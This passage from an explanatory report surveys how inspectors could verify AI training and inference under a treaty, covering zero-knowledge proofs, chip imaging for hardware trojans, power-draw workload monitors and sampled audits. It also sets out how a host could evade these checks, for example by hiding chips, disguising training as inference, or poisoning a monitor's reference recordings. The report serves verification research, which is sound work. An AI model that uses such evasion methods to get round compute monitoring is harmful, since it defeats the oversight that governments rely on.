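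Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain that many of these proofs use a method called sumcheck, which lets the host prove the total of a very long sum in a few steps. A sum of four numbers shows how it works. Suppose the host has committed to 3, 5, 2 and 7 and claims that they add up to 17. Both sides use a formula that extends the four numbers to other values of x and y:

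g(x, y) = 3(1 − x)(1 − y) + 5(1 − x)y + 2x(1 − y) + 7xy.

Setting x and y to 0 or 1 gives back the original numbers. The host adds g(x, 0) and g(x, 1) and sends the inspector the result, 8 + x. This equals 8 when x is 0 and 9 when x is 1, and the inspector confirms that these add up to 17. The inspector then picks a random value for x, such as 5. The host must now show that g(5, 0) and g(5, 1), which are −2 and 15, add up to 13.

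If the host had claimed a total of 18, it would have needed a false formula, such as 8 + 2x. At x = 5 this gives 18 instead of 13, so the host would have to defend a false claim about two terms. The two formulas agree only at x = 0, and in a real proof the inspector chooses x from billions of values or more. The next round reduces the two terms to one, which the inspector checks against the commitment. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds.

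Matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI, consists of sums like this. For functions that are awkward to write as sums, the host proves that each input-output pair appears in an agreed table. Random masks keep the numbers secret. As in the warhead protocol, the host commits before the inspector makes a random choice.

### What the proofs cost

Checking a proof usually takes milliseconds or seconds, but producing it takes much longer. Peigné-Lefebvre et al. and Xia et al. collected results for several systems, including the first two and the last in the table. A token is a word or part of a word.

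| System | What the host proves | Weights in the model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML, 2024 | One inference | 81 million | About an hour |
| zkLLM, 2024 | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 803 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT, October 2026 | Main operations in scoring 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 seconds |
| Company claim, reported in November 2026 | Text generation | 31 billion | 0.019 seconds per token |

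Training is harder to prove because the host has to account for every change to the weights. A system called VeriLoRA can prove one step of a light form of fine-tuning, which trains a small addition to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged. For a model with 13 billion weights, each step takes about 250 seconds to prove, roughly a thousand times as long as it takes to run. Proving a million such steps one after another would take nearly eight years.

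Proofs are even less practical for full training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote an estimate from the 2025 report by Baker and colleagues that proofs would multiply the computation needed for training by about 500,000. At that rate, the same machines would need almost a year to prove one minute of training.

Proofs also need a lot of memory, because they have to account for all the intermediate results. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one fine-tuning step for a model with 7 billion weights uses about 2.9 TB of memory in total. A single 80 GB chip can do it only by handling the model's layers one at a time.

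*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this computation by testing the finished model instead of proving how the host trained it. The inspector chooses a performance measure, and the host commits to the weights. The inspector then chooses the test data, so the host cannot tailor the weights to that data. The host proves the model's score without revealing the weights, and the computation required does not depend on how long the training took. The 131 seconds covers the main operations, which the researchers timed separately, rather than a complete audit.

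This would suit an agreement about what models can do, but not one that limits the computing or data used to train them. A host that needed a low score on a test of dangerous abilities could also commit to a weak model and hide the dangerous one. The inspector would need other evidence that the committed model is the one the host uses, as a warhead inspector needs evidence that the reference item is genuine.

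One figure in the table, from a company's blog post about a model with 31 billion weights, implies a cost per token about 20 times lower than zkLLM's, for a model more than twice the size. Xia and colleagues note that nobody has peer-reviewed the claim and warn that the systems they list use different hardware and security levels. The figure is too uncertain to rely on yet, but the cost of proving inference may be falling quickly. For training, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving randomly chosen parts of a run could keep the developer's extra cost below 10%, though nobody has built such a system.

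### Why proof arithmetic does not match chip arithmetic

The proofs require extra computation partly because they use a different kind of arithmetic from AI chips. A proof works in a finite field, such as the set of possible remainders when whole numbers are divided by a large prime. Calculations in a finite field are exact, and the order of addition doesn't affect the result.

AI chips use floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of significant digits and round off the rest. BF16, a common 16-bit format, cannot represent 257, so 256 + 1 rounds to 256. Adding another 1 gives 256 again. But if the chip adds the two ones first, it gets 256 + 2 = 258, which BF16 can represent. Chips often add in a more precise format, which makes these errors smaller but does not eliminate them. A chip splits a long sum among many parallel processes, which can finish in a different order each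 time, so two runs of the same program may give slightly different results.

To avoid this, existing systems convert the model's values to whole numbers or to a fixed number of decimal places, and prove the calculation on that version. A small difference may be acceptable for inference, but it matters more in training, where each step starts from the weights the previous step produced and differences can grow. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that such a proof covers a different computation from the one the chips carried out. The objection also applies in a milder form to the test by Liang and colleagues, because the proven score is for a whole-number copy of the model.

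The mismatch also slows the proof. Some systems use 256-bit numbers, and multiplying two of them in 32-bit pieces takes 64 smaller multiplications by the ordinary method. Xia and colleagues report that, until very recently, proof programs did not use the circuits that make AI chips fast, because those circuits handle 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. Newer proof systems reduce the slowdown by using shorter numbers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would instead build the chip's own rounding rules into the proof, which also requires the chips to add numbers in the same order every time.

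### What a valid proof leaves open

Even a proof that took little compute and matched the chip's arithmetic exactly would show only that certain committed numbers satisfy certain equations. The inspector would still not know whether the host has undeclared chips, whether the declared machines did the work, whether the record is complete, or whether the chips have hidden functions.

Suppose a host owns 100,000 chips but declares only 90,000. It supplies a valid proof for every job on the declared chips and uses the other 10,000 to train a banned model. If each hidden chip performs 400 trillion operations a second, a plausible rate for the Nvidia chips that trained Meta's Llama 3.1, together they will pass 10²⁵ operations in about a month. The proofs will not reveal this training. The warhead passports had the same gap. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory rather than search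 for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at training one model across many sites.

A proof also doesn't show where or when a computation took place. A host could train a permitted model in January, keep the proofs, and submit them in June as a record of that month's work at a declared data centre, while the data centre trained something else. The inspector could prevent this by supplying a random number in June that the host must use in the computation. But the host could then do the permitted work on rented machines abroad, leaving the declared ones free. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that, without an independent witness, a host could produce consistent records of "phantom computations", and they propose monitoring the network between the machines. A signed report could identify the chip that did the work, as long as nobody had extracted the chip's key.

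The declared machines may have done other work besides the jobs in the record. Over 30 days, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the host proves jobs that took 5 million chip-hours and says that the chips were otherwise idle, 2.2 million are unaccounted for. At 400 trillion operations a second, a chip could perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, so four such months would be enough to train a secret model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Scher and Thiergart suggest adding up the verified work to show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. However, the host could claim that the permitted jobs took all 7.2 million, since a proof that a job produced the right result doesn't show how long it took. The inspector therefore needs to know how fast the chips could have done the work, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem. Power measurements could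 help to show whether the chips were idle.

Hidden functions are harder to rule out because a chip can do all its declared work correctly and still have one. For example, a certain sequence of numbers in the input might make the chip stop recording its activity for an hour, much as Vavrek and colleagues' malicious detector code acted only at a set time. The proofs for the declared work would still be valid, and a signed report would not help because the same chip writes it. The manufacturer might also have added a circuit that steals the host's weights by copying them and sending them out in ordinary network traffic. Baker and colleagues want a way to look for such circuits by scanning a chip's physical layout and checking that it matches the published design.

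## Testing AI chips and their power use against a reference

A digital proof cannot show whether a chip has a hidden function, because that depends on the chip itself. Warhead inspectors would compare the object with a reference item. Chip engineers do the same and call the trusted chip the "golden" chip. Each part of the warhead method has a rough counterpart for chips:

| Warhead inspection | Counterpart for AI chips | Where the two differ |
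|---|---|---|
| Reference warhead | A golden chip | Inspectors can take apart other chips from the same batch |
| Hoax | An altered chip | A hoax differs in a lot of material, an altered chip perhaps in a few transistors |
| Preload | A stored complement of the golden chip's readings | A chip's readings depend on what it is running |
| Flat image | A constant reading | Genuine chips of the same design differ slightly |

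### Power and timing

An engineer can compare the power use of two chips by running the same program on both and measuring the current they draw. Extra circuits draw extra current, so this can reveal a large alteration, but a small one is much harder to find. An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors, according to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Adding 1,000 more would increase that number by one part in 80 million, while the power draw of two genuine chips can differ by a few per cent. To detect such a small change, the engineer would have to keep most of the chip inactive and activate the altered part without knowing where it is.

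Timing comparisons test individual circuits. A signal takes a certain time to pass through a chain of transistors, and connecting something extra to a wire slows the signal slightly. Engineers have worked on using these delays to detect malicious changes since at least 2008. *T-TER* (2019), a paper on tamper-evident chip wiring, cites two papers on the method from 2008.

Suppose a signal normally takes 500 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) to travel along a path, and an alteration adds 5 picoseconds. Ordinary variation between chips could hide this 1% change. Comparing the path with its neighbours on the same chip helps, because manufacturing variations tend to affect them all similarly. But the engineer still has to measure a path that the alteration affects.

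### Imaging the circuits

An inspector who has a chip's design files can compare them with pictures of the chip and does not need a golden chip. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a 2023 test of this method. The researchers photographed four chips with an electron microscope. They could not alter finished chips, so they made 40 small changes to the design files and checked whether a program could find the mismatches.

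The program found 37 of the 40 changes. It found all of those on the three older generations of chip, with features of 90, 65 and 40 nanometres (nm), but missed three on the 28 nm chip. It also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small ready-made circuits from which engineers assemble a chip. That is a good rate, but at that rate a chip with a billion cells would produce more than 300,000 false alarms. Current AI chips also have features much smaller than 28 nm.

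In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) used the same pictures to test whether the program missed changes because the pictures were poor or because some cells really look alike. They compared the positions of vias, the vertical connections that appear as bright dots, between two cells and calculated the share that lined up. If each cell has eight vias and six pairs line up, 12 of the 16 vias match and the score is 0.75.

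Most pairs of cells with different functions scored low. The average was 0.35 to 0.37 for the older generations and 0.5 at 28 nm. But five pairs at 28 nm scored a perfect 1, as did one pair each at 40 and 90 nm. In many of the closest pairs, one cell does the opposite of the other, for example passing on a signal unchanged where the other inverts it. In the design of a small open-source processor, swapping two such cells at 28 nm gave every program full control of the system.

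The new method found all of the 2023 changes, including the three the first program missed, and raised fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. It still missed most swaps between the most similar cells, so better pictures of the same kind may not be enough. Designers can avoid the look-alike cells with little downside, but they have to do so before the factory makes the chip.

Preparing a chip for this kind of microscopy destroys it. X-rays can show the inside of a chip without the need to cut through it layer by layer, but at the highest resolution they cover only a tiny area. *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography* (2024) reports a resolution of 4 nm, fine enough to study individual transistors. The sample, cut from a commercial chip, was less than 5 micrometres across, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. A large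 AI chip covers about 800 square millimetres, roughly 40 million times the area of that sample.

More recent work has not closed this gap. For *BeST* (2026), researchers imaged part of a commercial 40 nm chip with a particle accelerator in Hamburg. They had to thin the chip from the back and then scan a beam less than a micrometre wide over 2,116 points. Chip factories need results within about a day, but *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) finds that they have no good way to image chips quickly in-house, without damage, at resolutions finer than 500 nm.

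### Changes that leave the shapes alone

Even a perfect picture of the cells and wiring could miss a change to the doping, the impurities that control how each transistor conducts electricity. The silicon keeps its shape and is still almost pure, so it looks the same in an ordinary picture. In 2014, Philippe's group knew of no way to detect this kind of hardware Trojan.

Dorschel and colleagues note that some electron-microscope techniques can show differences in doping, but they expect that doing this well across a whole chip would be expensive and difficult. An inspector might use these techniques only on the most sensitive circuits, such as those that protect a signing key.

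### Unclonable functions and seals

Once inspectors have checked a chip, they need to know that the host has not replaced it. Some chips contain a physical unclonable function, in this case a circuit whose responses depend on tiny manufacturing variations. Inspectors can use these responses to confirm that the chip is still the same one, much as they can use the radio fingerprint of a sealed room. In both cases, the host might learn to predict the responses.

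A seal can show whether someone has opened an enclosure since the inspector closed it. Baker and colleagues say engineers still have to develop tamper-proof enclosures for AI servers. Ansari argues that tamper-evident equipment, which reveals a host's interference afterwards but doesn't prevent it, could be enough for a treaty. This standard is easier to meet, and it should deter a host that wants to keep its cheating secret.

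Neither method can detect a hidden function that was already in the chip when it left the factory, because the seal will still be intact and the unclonable function will still give the right responses.

### Destroying a sample

Chips are much easier to test than warheads because inspectors can pick some at random and destroy them. As in the earlier sampling example, a random sample of 300 will usually include an altered chip if 1% of the stock is altered. At $30,000 per chip, the sample would cost $9 million, or 0.3% of the price of 100,000 chips. No country would let a rival dismantle 300 of its warheads, and dismantling even one would reveal the design.

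Sampling also makes it easier to find a trustworthy reference. Inspectors can measure the power and timing of 20 chips, destroy 15 to confirm that they match the design, and keep the other five as golden chips.

The sample is much less useful if only a few chips are altered or if the laboratory fails to recognise the alteration. If the manufacturer has put the same hidden function into every chip, they will all match, and the inspectors will have to find the function by studying the design.

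Inspectors have little need for a zero-knowledge comparison of ordinary commercial chips, because they can destroy a sample to examine it. Any buyer can take an H100 apart, so a host reveals little by letting an inspector do so, as long as the host first erases any stored data and keys.

Secrecy matters more for a chip that a company or an army designs for its own use. The host might want to prove that every chip matches a reference without exposing the layout. In principle, it could mask an X-ray image with a physical negative, as the warhead researchers did with neutrons. But the host would have to align the negative with features a few nanometres wide, while the warhead researchers aligned theirs to about 10 micrometres, thousands of times coarser.

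### Recognising a workload from its power draw

An unaltered chip can still do banned work, which inspectors can't detect by destroying sample chips. Measuring a chip's power draw may help, because different kinds of work make the current rise and fall in different ways.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other workloads, including sitting idle. A program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training was recognisable mainly by a brief dip in power when the chip updates the model's weights. The power dips because this step mostly moves data in and out of memory.

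The researchers then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways:

- splitting the weight update into smaller pieces
- slowing the training down
- mixing in ordinary inference
- mixing inference with a light form of fine-tuning that changes few weights.

The researchers tested each disguise against a program trained on the other three. These programs detected the light fine-tuning only 48% to 88% of the time, but the others at least 99%. Also checking for the dip in power raised the lowest figures to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

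Readings from the chip's own power sensors are easier to use but easier to fake, because the host's software collects them and could replay old ones while the chip does something else. Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari reached 98% accuracy with such readings in 2026, but only 43% against the hardest disguise.

### Checking work against a recorded signature

A program that looks for training has to recognise disguises nobody has invented yet. Scher and Thiergart expected this to be difficult against a well-resourced state. They suggested that inspectors instead record a chip's activity during permitted work and investigate any later activity that looks different.

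*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on an H200 running a small model with 168 million weights. A program learned what the current looked like while the chip read prompts, generated text or sat idle. It had no examples of training, yet it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second recordings that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. On a separate test day, it detected all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds.

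Ansari pointed out in April 2026 that no published study had given a false alarm rate for detecting training from power. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was active for only about half an hour of that time. One alarm is too few to establish a rate. If one every 8.8 hours were typical, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, and inspectors would need a way to dismiss most of them automatically.

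Kimpson compares the recordings of permitted work to the template in a warhead inspection, and such a template is useful only if the reference item is genuine. When the recordings left out idle time, the monitor raised alarms almost continuously whenever the chip was idle, so an inspector would notice the mistake. Deliberate tampering was harder to notice. A set of 340 reference recordings determined how unusual a signal had to be to cause an alarm. Adding 18 recordings of training (90 seconds' worth) to that set was enough to make the monitor miss one kind of hidden training entirely, without causing extra alarms.

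Inspectors can test the monitor by running some training and checking that it raises an alarm. The Sandia panel wanted a similar test for warhead inspections but could not find a way to do it without revealing secrets. The test is easier with chips, because the inspector can train a public model. The tampered monitor still detected ordinary training, though, so it would have passed a test that used only that. The inspector has to test with training that is disguised in the way they are worried about.

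The reference also needs recordings from several days. When Kimpson used four minutes of recordings from one day, the monitor flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which may not be training.

A meter on the supply to a whole data centre would be easier to install than one on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated this kind of metering. Many chips training one model compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. The paper's program tracked this rhythm as it drifted and detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false alarm rate.

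A simulated host could hide up to 73% of these five-minute periods by widely varying the amount of work in each step. Over a full day, the meter still detected at least 87% of such runs. In small training experiments, this disguise took 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result. These results are encouraging, but the power readings came from a model of a data centre, and other machines with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

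### How much work a power reading can hide

Recognising training is easier than measuring how much computing took place. The energy for each operation depends on the chip's voltage, the format of the numbers and even their values, all of which the host controls. In Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, the researchers calculate how much hidden work this allows. The energy reading is the sum of three parts:

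energy = e_d × D + e_h × H + overhead,

where D and H are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, e_d and e_h are the energy each kind needs, and the overhead covers things like cooling. The inspector sees only the total. A cheating host does the declared work as efficiently as it can and spends the energy it saves on hidden work. The most it can hide is

H = [(highest e_d − lowest e_d) × D + uncertainty in overhead] / lowest e_h,

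provided that the chip has time for it.

Suppose the host declares 100 operations that could each take between 1 and 1.4 joules. Suppose also that the overhead is uncertain by 10 joules and a hidden operation takes at least 0.8 joules. The host can then hide (0.4 × 100 + 10) / 0.8, or about 62 operations, without using more energy than an honest host might.

From measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, the researchers calculated that a host could hide at most 1.16 times the work the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format. The limit can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a shorter, faster format. It assumes the best case for the host in every respect, but the researchers also found an actual schedule that hid at least 0.41 times the full-speed amount. Under the tightest restrictions, which included letting an inspector repeat the declared work under known conditions,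 the limit fell to 0.059.

A host with 10,000 A100s, each capable of 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, could hide 10²⁵ operations in about a month at the highest limit, three months at 0.41 and 21 months at the lowest. This assumes all operations are equally useful for training, which favours the host. Even so, a power meter alone is a poor way to enforce a limit on computing.

### A thought experiment: preloading a power meter

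No prototype in these studies applies physical zero-knowledge to AI hardware. Kimpson's is the closest to a template inspection, but its sensor gives the inspector a full recording of the current. A host might object, because such signals can reveal secrets. Kimpson and colleagues cite research in which observers worked out a model's structure from a chip's magnetic field. What follows is only a thought experiment about whether a preload could hide the recording.

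In a hypothetical test, a meter adds up the energy a chip uses in each half-second and shows the totals only at the end. During training, the chip alternates between half a second of computing at 600 watts, which uses 300 joules, and half a second of communication at 300 watts, which uses 150. The host and inspector agree that every total should be 350 joules. The host secretly preloads the meter with 50 joules for each computing period and 200 for each communication period, so an honest run gives 350 joules for every period.

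The host prepares two such meters. The inspector randomly assigns one to a reference run, which both sides accept as permitted work, and the other to the run being tested. If the host has adjusted one meter to suit a different job, the host has a 50% chance of being caught. If the host preloads both meters honestly but runs a job that uses 320 joules in each computing period, those totals will be 370.

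The host has to fix the preloads beforehand. A device that instead adjusted its power draw to keep the total at 700 watts would also give a flat reading and hide the workload, but it would hide a banned training run too.

The most obvious problem is that workloads vary. A warhead stays the same between the preload and the measurement, but the power a chip uses for inference depends on when users send requests and what they ask. The host can't predict this, so it can't prepare the right preload. According to Baker and colleagues, predicting the power draw of even a known workload is an open problem.

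Training is more regular, but its timing still varies too much for this test. In the data-centre simulation, the length of each step varies randomly by about 10%. If the steps average one second, the timing error typically reaches half a second after about 25 steps. The computing periods then coincide with the preloads meant for communication periods and give totals of 500 joules, while the communication periods give totals of 200 joules. An honest host would fail the test in less than half a minute and reveal its secret pattern. Adding up the energy over an hour would avoid this, but also let the host hide work anywhere within that hour.

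Noise in the power readings is another problem, because it can reveal something about the chip and its work. Neutron counts follow the Poisson distribution, so a suitable preload gives every detector the same spread as well as the same average. But about 3 × 10²⁰ electrons flow each second through a chip drawing 600 watts at 12 volts, and the Poisson variation in that number is less than one part in ten billion. Almost all the variation that a meter records therefore comes from the chip and its work.

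Suppose the energy typically varies by 3 joules in computing periods and 10 joules in communication periods. All the totals average 350, but an inspector with enough of them could use the spread to tell the two kinds of period apart. The host could randomly vary the computing preloads by about 9.5 joules, which would bring the spread of those totals up to 10. However, it would need to know the exact shape of the variation and whether a high reading tends to be followed by another. The extra noise would also make small amounts of hidden work harder to detect.

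The most serious problem is that the host can shape the signal by changing how much energy a chip uses, whereas a block of lead lets through a fixed share of neutrons. The host could run the permitted job more efficiently, at 220 joules per computing period instead of 300, and spend the other 80 on hidden training. Every total would still be 350 joules. The inspector's random choice between the meters would not help, because the host would have preloaded both honestly and the disguised run would match either preload.

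Warhead inspectors make a convincing hoax harder to build by choosing the angle at which they examine the object. Similarly, an AI inspector could choose a moment at random and ask the host to repeat the work done then at a fixed clock speed. This would make it harder for the host to adjust the energy use. But someone would have to record the work and run it again, and the power readings would no longer be the main evidence.

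## Recording AI workloads and checking random samples, 2026

Harack points out in *AI Verification* (2026) that governments may one day want evidence that a rival's civilian data centres are not doing military work, or that nobody is building a superintelligence. Like Scher and Thiergart, he doubts that the protected areas in current AI chips would withstand a determined attack by a state such as the United States or China.

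Two designs from 2026, neither yet built, try to work without those protections. Both record a data centre's work as hashes while it happens and let the inspector check a random sample later. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes rerunning the sampled jobs in a sealed room. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want the host to prove sampled steps of a training run without revealing them.

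Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, and published the draft to get corrections from specialists. As mentioned earlier, the draft argues against building chips that both rivals would have to trust.

### Recording the traffic

Cankaya assumes the host and inspector are rival states, each working with all its own companies. The hardest violation to detect is a permitted model doing banned work, such as running a covert influence campaign. Measuring total computing or power use would not reveal this, so the system has to record individual jobs.

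The host's AI chips sit in groups of perhaps a few hundred, and each group can communicate with the outside only through monitored optical cables. A splitter, made by fusing the glass cores of two or more fibres, sends a copy of the light to the inspector's network tap. The tap cuts the data stream into pieces, hashes each one, and sends out only the signed hashes. It has no software and cannot detect where one file ends and the next begins.

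Suppose a customer asks a model to summarise a contract. The request and the answer pass through the cable, mixed with file transfers and other customers' traffic, and the tap turns that stretch of traffic into hashes 5,001 to 5,004. Both sides receive the hashes. The host recalculates them from its own copy of the traffic, which confirms that the tap has sent nothing else. The host then stores the traffic and records, in a list called a manifest, that these four hashes cover one request and its answer.

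The tap does not timestamp its messages, because the last digits of a timestamp could carry a hidden message. Instead, each side records when the hashes arrive.

Stock exchanges and telephone companies already copy traffic this way. The Frankfurt exchange used 60 devices to copy, timestamp and store its trading data. But Cankaya knows of no commercial tap that hashes traffic at full speed with fixed circuits and no software, so somebody would have to build one.

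### Running a sample again

A month later, the inspector picks hashes 5,001 to 5,004. The host must bring the stored traffic, the model's weights and the settings used for the job into a sealed room on its own site. The room contains at least three computers: one trusted by the host, one by the inspector and one by a third party. Each computer checks that the traffic matches the hashes, runs the job again and compares the result with the recorded answer. It then checks whether the model was approved and whether the use was allowed.

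If the computers get matching results, they release a verdict, which can be as short as the hashes of the checked data. The contract, the summary and the weights never leave the building, even encrypted.

Running a large model takes fast AI chips, which are too complex for even their owner to secure fully. Cankaya therefore has each side put a small, simple computer in charge of a fast one. The small computer passes on the question but withholds the answer that the host recorded, so malicious code on the fast computer can't just repeat it. The fast computer can produce a matching answer only by doing the calculation.

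If the host cannot produce the traffic, or the traffic does not match the hashes, the host fails the check outright. If the traffic matches but the new result differs, the host may have lied about the job, or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the three computers disagree, they release no verdict and the two sides investigate.

The inspector can also recheck old records with better screening software, so a host planning to cheat would have to worry about tests that nobody has written yet. This partly answers Harack's concern that a host who knows a test in advance can prepare work that passes it, because the work is already on record when the inspector chooses the test.

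The test may also be secret. For example, Harack notes that a test for knowledge of biological weapons may have to contain some of that knowledge. Cankaya suggests that the small computers could check that both sides have signed a program before running it, but the host would presumably want to read the program before signing, which could reveal the test. Harack proposes checking in the jointly overseen data centre described earlier, using software that hides each side's data from the other. That would protect the inspector's tests better, but the host's data would have to leave its site.

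### Which parts both sides have to trust

Each side relies on its own computer to reach the right answer. To make sure that everyone receives the same data and that nothing else gets out, Cankaya depends on parts simple enough for both sides to inspect: splitters, one-way optical links and the enclosures around the equipment.

A one-way link has a laser only at the sending end and a light detector only at the receiving end. The inspector can use such a link to send its choice of hashes into the sealed room without receiving anything back through it. The host monitors the link with splitters to confirm that no light travels the wrong way.

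Outgoing messages are more difficult because the inspector's computer might send the correct verdict but vary the timing or colour of its light pulses to leak a secret. The host's equipment therefore receives each message, turns it into an electrical signal and sends it on with a new laser, at random times or in batches. The host could change the message in the process, so another splitter returns a copy of the forwarded light to the inspector's computer, which compares it with the original.

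A splitter is much easier to check than a chip because it is a piece of fused glass with no circuits. An inspector can examine it under a microscope, or swap it for a spare without warning and take the original to a laboratory. The bubble detectors in the Princeton warhead protocol were also attractive because they had no circuits and were easy to check.

The two sides must jointly trust a few things besides the optical parts. Guards and cameras must monitor who enters the building and what they touch. Sensors must detect radio and sound signals, and both sides must check the sensors. The three computers also need different designs and suppliers, because a shared flaw could make all three give the same wrong verdict. Still, people can see and inspect most of these things, an advantage over a processor with billions of transistors.

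### What a clean audit bounds

If n random checks find no violations, the sampling formula from the first section gives 95% confidence that less than about 3/n of requests break the rules.

Cankaya applies this to a fleet of 200,000 processors that answers 17 billion requests a day. In this calculation, the host proves the sampled answers with zkLLM, and one processor produces about 108 proofs a day for a model with 13 billion weights. The last column is the limit multiplied by the number of requests.

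| Processors making proofs | Share of fleet | Proofs a day | Limit on banned share | Banned requests within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005% | 108 | 2.7% | 460 million |
| 10 | 0.005% | 1,080 | 0.28% | 48 million |
| 100 | 0.05% | 10,800 | 0.028% | 4.8 million |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 108,000 | 0.0028% | 480,000 |

Only a hundred processors would be needed to limit the banned share of requests to 0.028%, by checking one request in 1.6 million. That limit would make it very hard to run an unapproved model for the general public, but it would still allow up to 4.8 million banned requests a day.

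If the host makes only 1,000 banned requests a day, the same audit has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of sampling one of them on any given day, and about a 21% chance over a year. If those requests help to design a weapon, the inspector will probably never find out. Random sampling works well for enforcing limits on how much of something a host does, but it is a poor way to enforce bans on things that matter even in small amounts.

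If the screening software misses half of the violations, the 0.028% limit rises to 0.056%. The software may do worse against a project in which each request looks harmless by itself. The limit also applies to the number of requests, not the computing they use. If the banned requests were a hundred times as long as the average, 0.028% of requests could take up nearly 3% of the computing. The inspector could correct for this by making long requests more likely to be sampled.

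Proofs take longer for larger models. For a model 100 times the size, Cankaya multiplies the time per proof by only ten, because zkLLM's time grew roughly with the square root of model size. The host would then need 1,000 processors to reach the 0.028% limit. This estimate extends the trend far beyond the largest model anyone tested with zkLLM. If the time grew in proportion to size instead, reaching the same limit would take 10,000 processors, or 5% of the fleet.

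Cankaya keeps proofs as a fallback, to replace the sealed room if they become practical enough. Rerunning the jobs takes much less work than proving them. One processor running at the fleet's average speed could repeat 10,800 requests in about three hours, although reproducing every rounding error would take longer.

### Proving sampled training steps

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues base their cost estimates on a run of 100,000 training steps for a model the size of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights.

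Before training starts, the host publishes a hash that commits it to a training procedure, data and initial weights. The inspector also publishes a hash, which commits it to a secret random number that will later determine which steps to check. The inspector then picks random items from the committed data, and the host must run a full training step on them and prove that it did so correctly. This shows that the declared procedure runs and produces the declared result.

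During training, the chips hash six sets of intermediate results in every layer of the model at every step. Each step's hashes are linked to those of the previous step. Network taps also hash the messages that pass between machines, to guard against the phantom computations described earlier.

When the run ends, the inspector signs the last link in the chain and reveals the random number. The host loads the stored weights for each selected step, repeats the step and feeds the results into a program that produces a zero-knowledge proof. The program checks that the results match the earlier hashes, that the arithmetic is right and that the numbers sent between machines also appear in the taps' record. The inspector receives a proof of about 200 KB and does not learn the model's weights or design.

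Even within a selected step, the program checks only some of the arithmetic. One of the larger tables of numbers in such a model has 2,048 rows and 16,384 columns, or 33.6 million entries, and the program checks 4,605 of them. If 1% of the entries were wrong, the chance of missing them all would be about 10⁻²⁰.

Sampling the steps gives much weaker protection. If the host cheated in 1% of steps, a check of 1,000 steps would miss this about four times in 100,000. But if the host cheated in one step out of 100,000, the check would catch it only 1% of the time. Missing one step hardly matters for a limit on total computing, because one step adds very little to the total. It could matter for a rule about training data if a few steps on banned data were enough to teach the model something dangerous.

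A limit on computing is also easier to enforce because a host that exceeded it would contradict its own declarations. If the host secretly trained a larger model, the weights would not fit the declared design. Extra training steps would produce more messages between machines than the host had declared. If the host used twice as much data as it had committed to, half of the steps would use undeclared data, and seven random checks would have a 99% chance of revealing this. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the proofs needed to enforce such a limit would cost $15,000 to $25,000 for a $100 million training run.

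### Checking the chip's own arithmetic

Freivalds' algorithm is a well-known shortcut for checking a multiplication of two large tables of numbers. It multiplies both the original tables and the claimed result by the same random column of numbers and compares the outcomes. With exact arithmetic, this almost always exposes a wrong result. But AI chips round their results, so the shortcut would also reject correct work from an honest host.

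Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore have the proof follow the chip's calculation one operation at a time. It splits each number into a sign, an exponent and a string of significant digits, all whole numbers that a proof can handle exactly. It then checks each multiplication, addition and rounding in the order that the host declared. They estimate that one multiplication and addition takes about 90 elementary conditions in the proof. There are so many of these operations that the program can check only a sample of entries.

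### Measured costs and estimates

The claimed extra cost to the host of 2% to 10% is based on a measurement on a small system and estimates for a much larger one.

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the arithmetic repeatable | 1.6% to 8.2% more time per step | Measured on a model with 7 billion weights and eight H100 chips |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5% to 1.5% | Estimated for an optimised program |
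| Total extra cost of training | About 2% to 10% | Estimated for a model with 405 billion weights |
| Proofs for a mixed set of checks | 0.33% of a $100 million budget | Estimated from an assumed proving speed |
| First deployable version | About 36 months | Estimated, and dependent on 13 unsolved problems |

The measured overhead rose with the length of the text the model processed at once, from 1.6% for 2,048 tokens to 3.9% for 4,096 and 8.2% for 8,192, so it might exceed 10% for longer texts.

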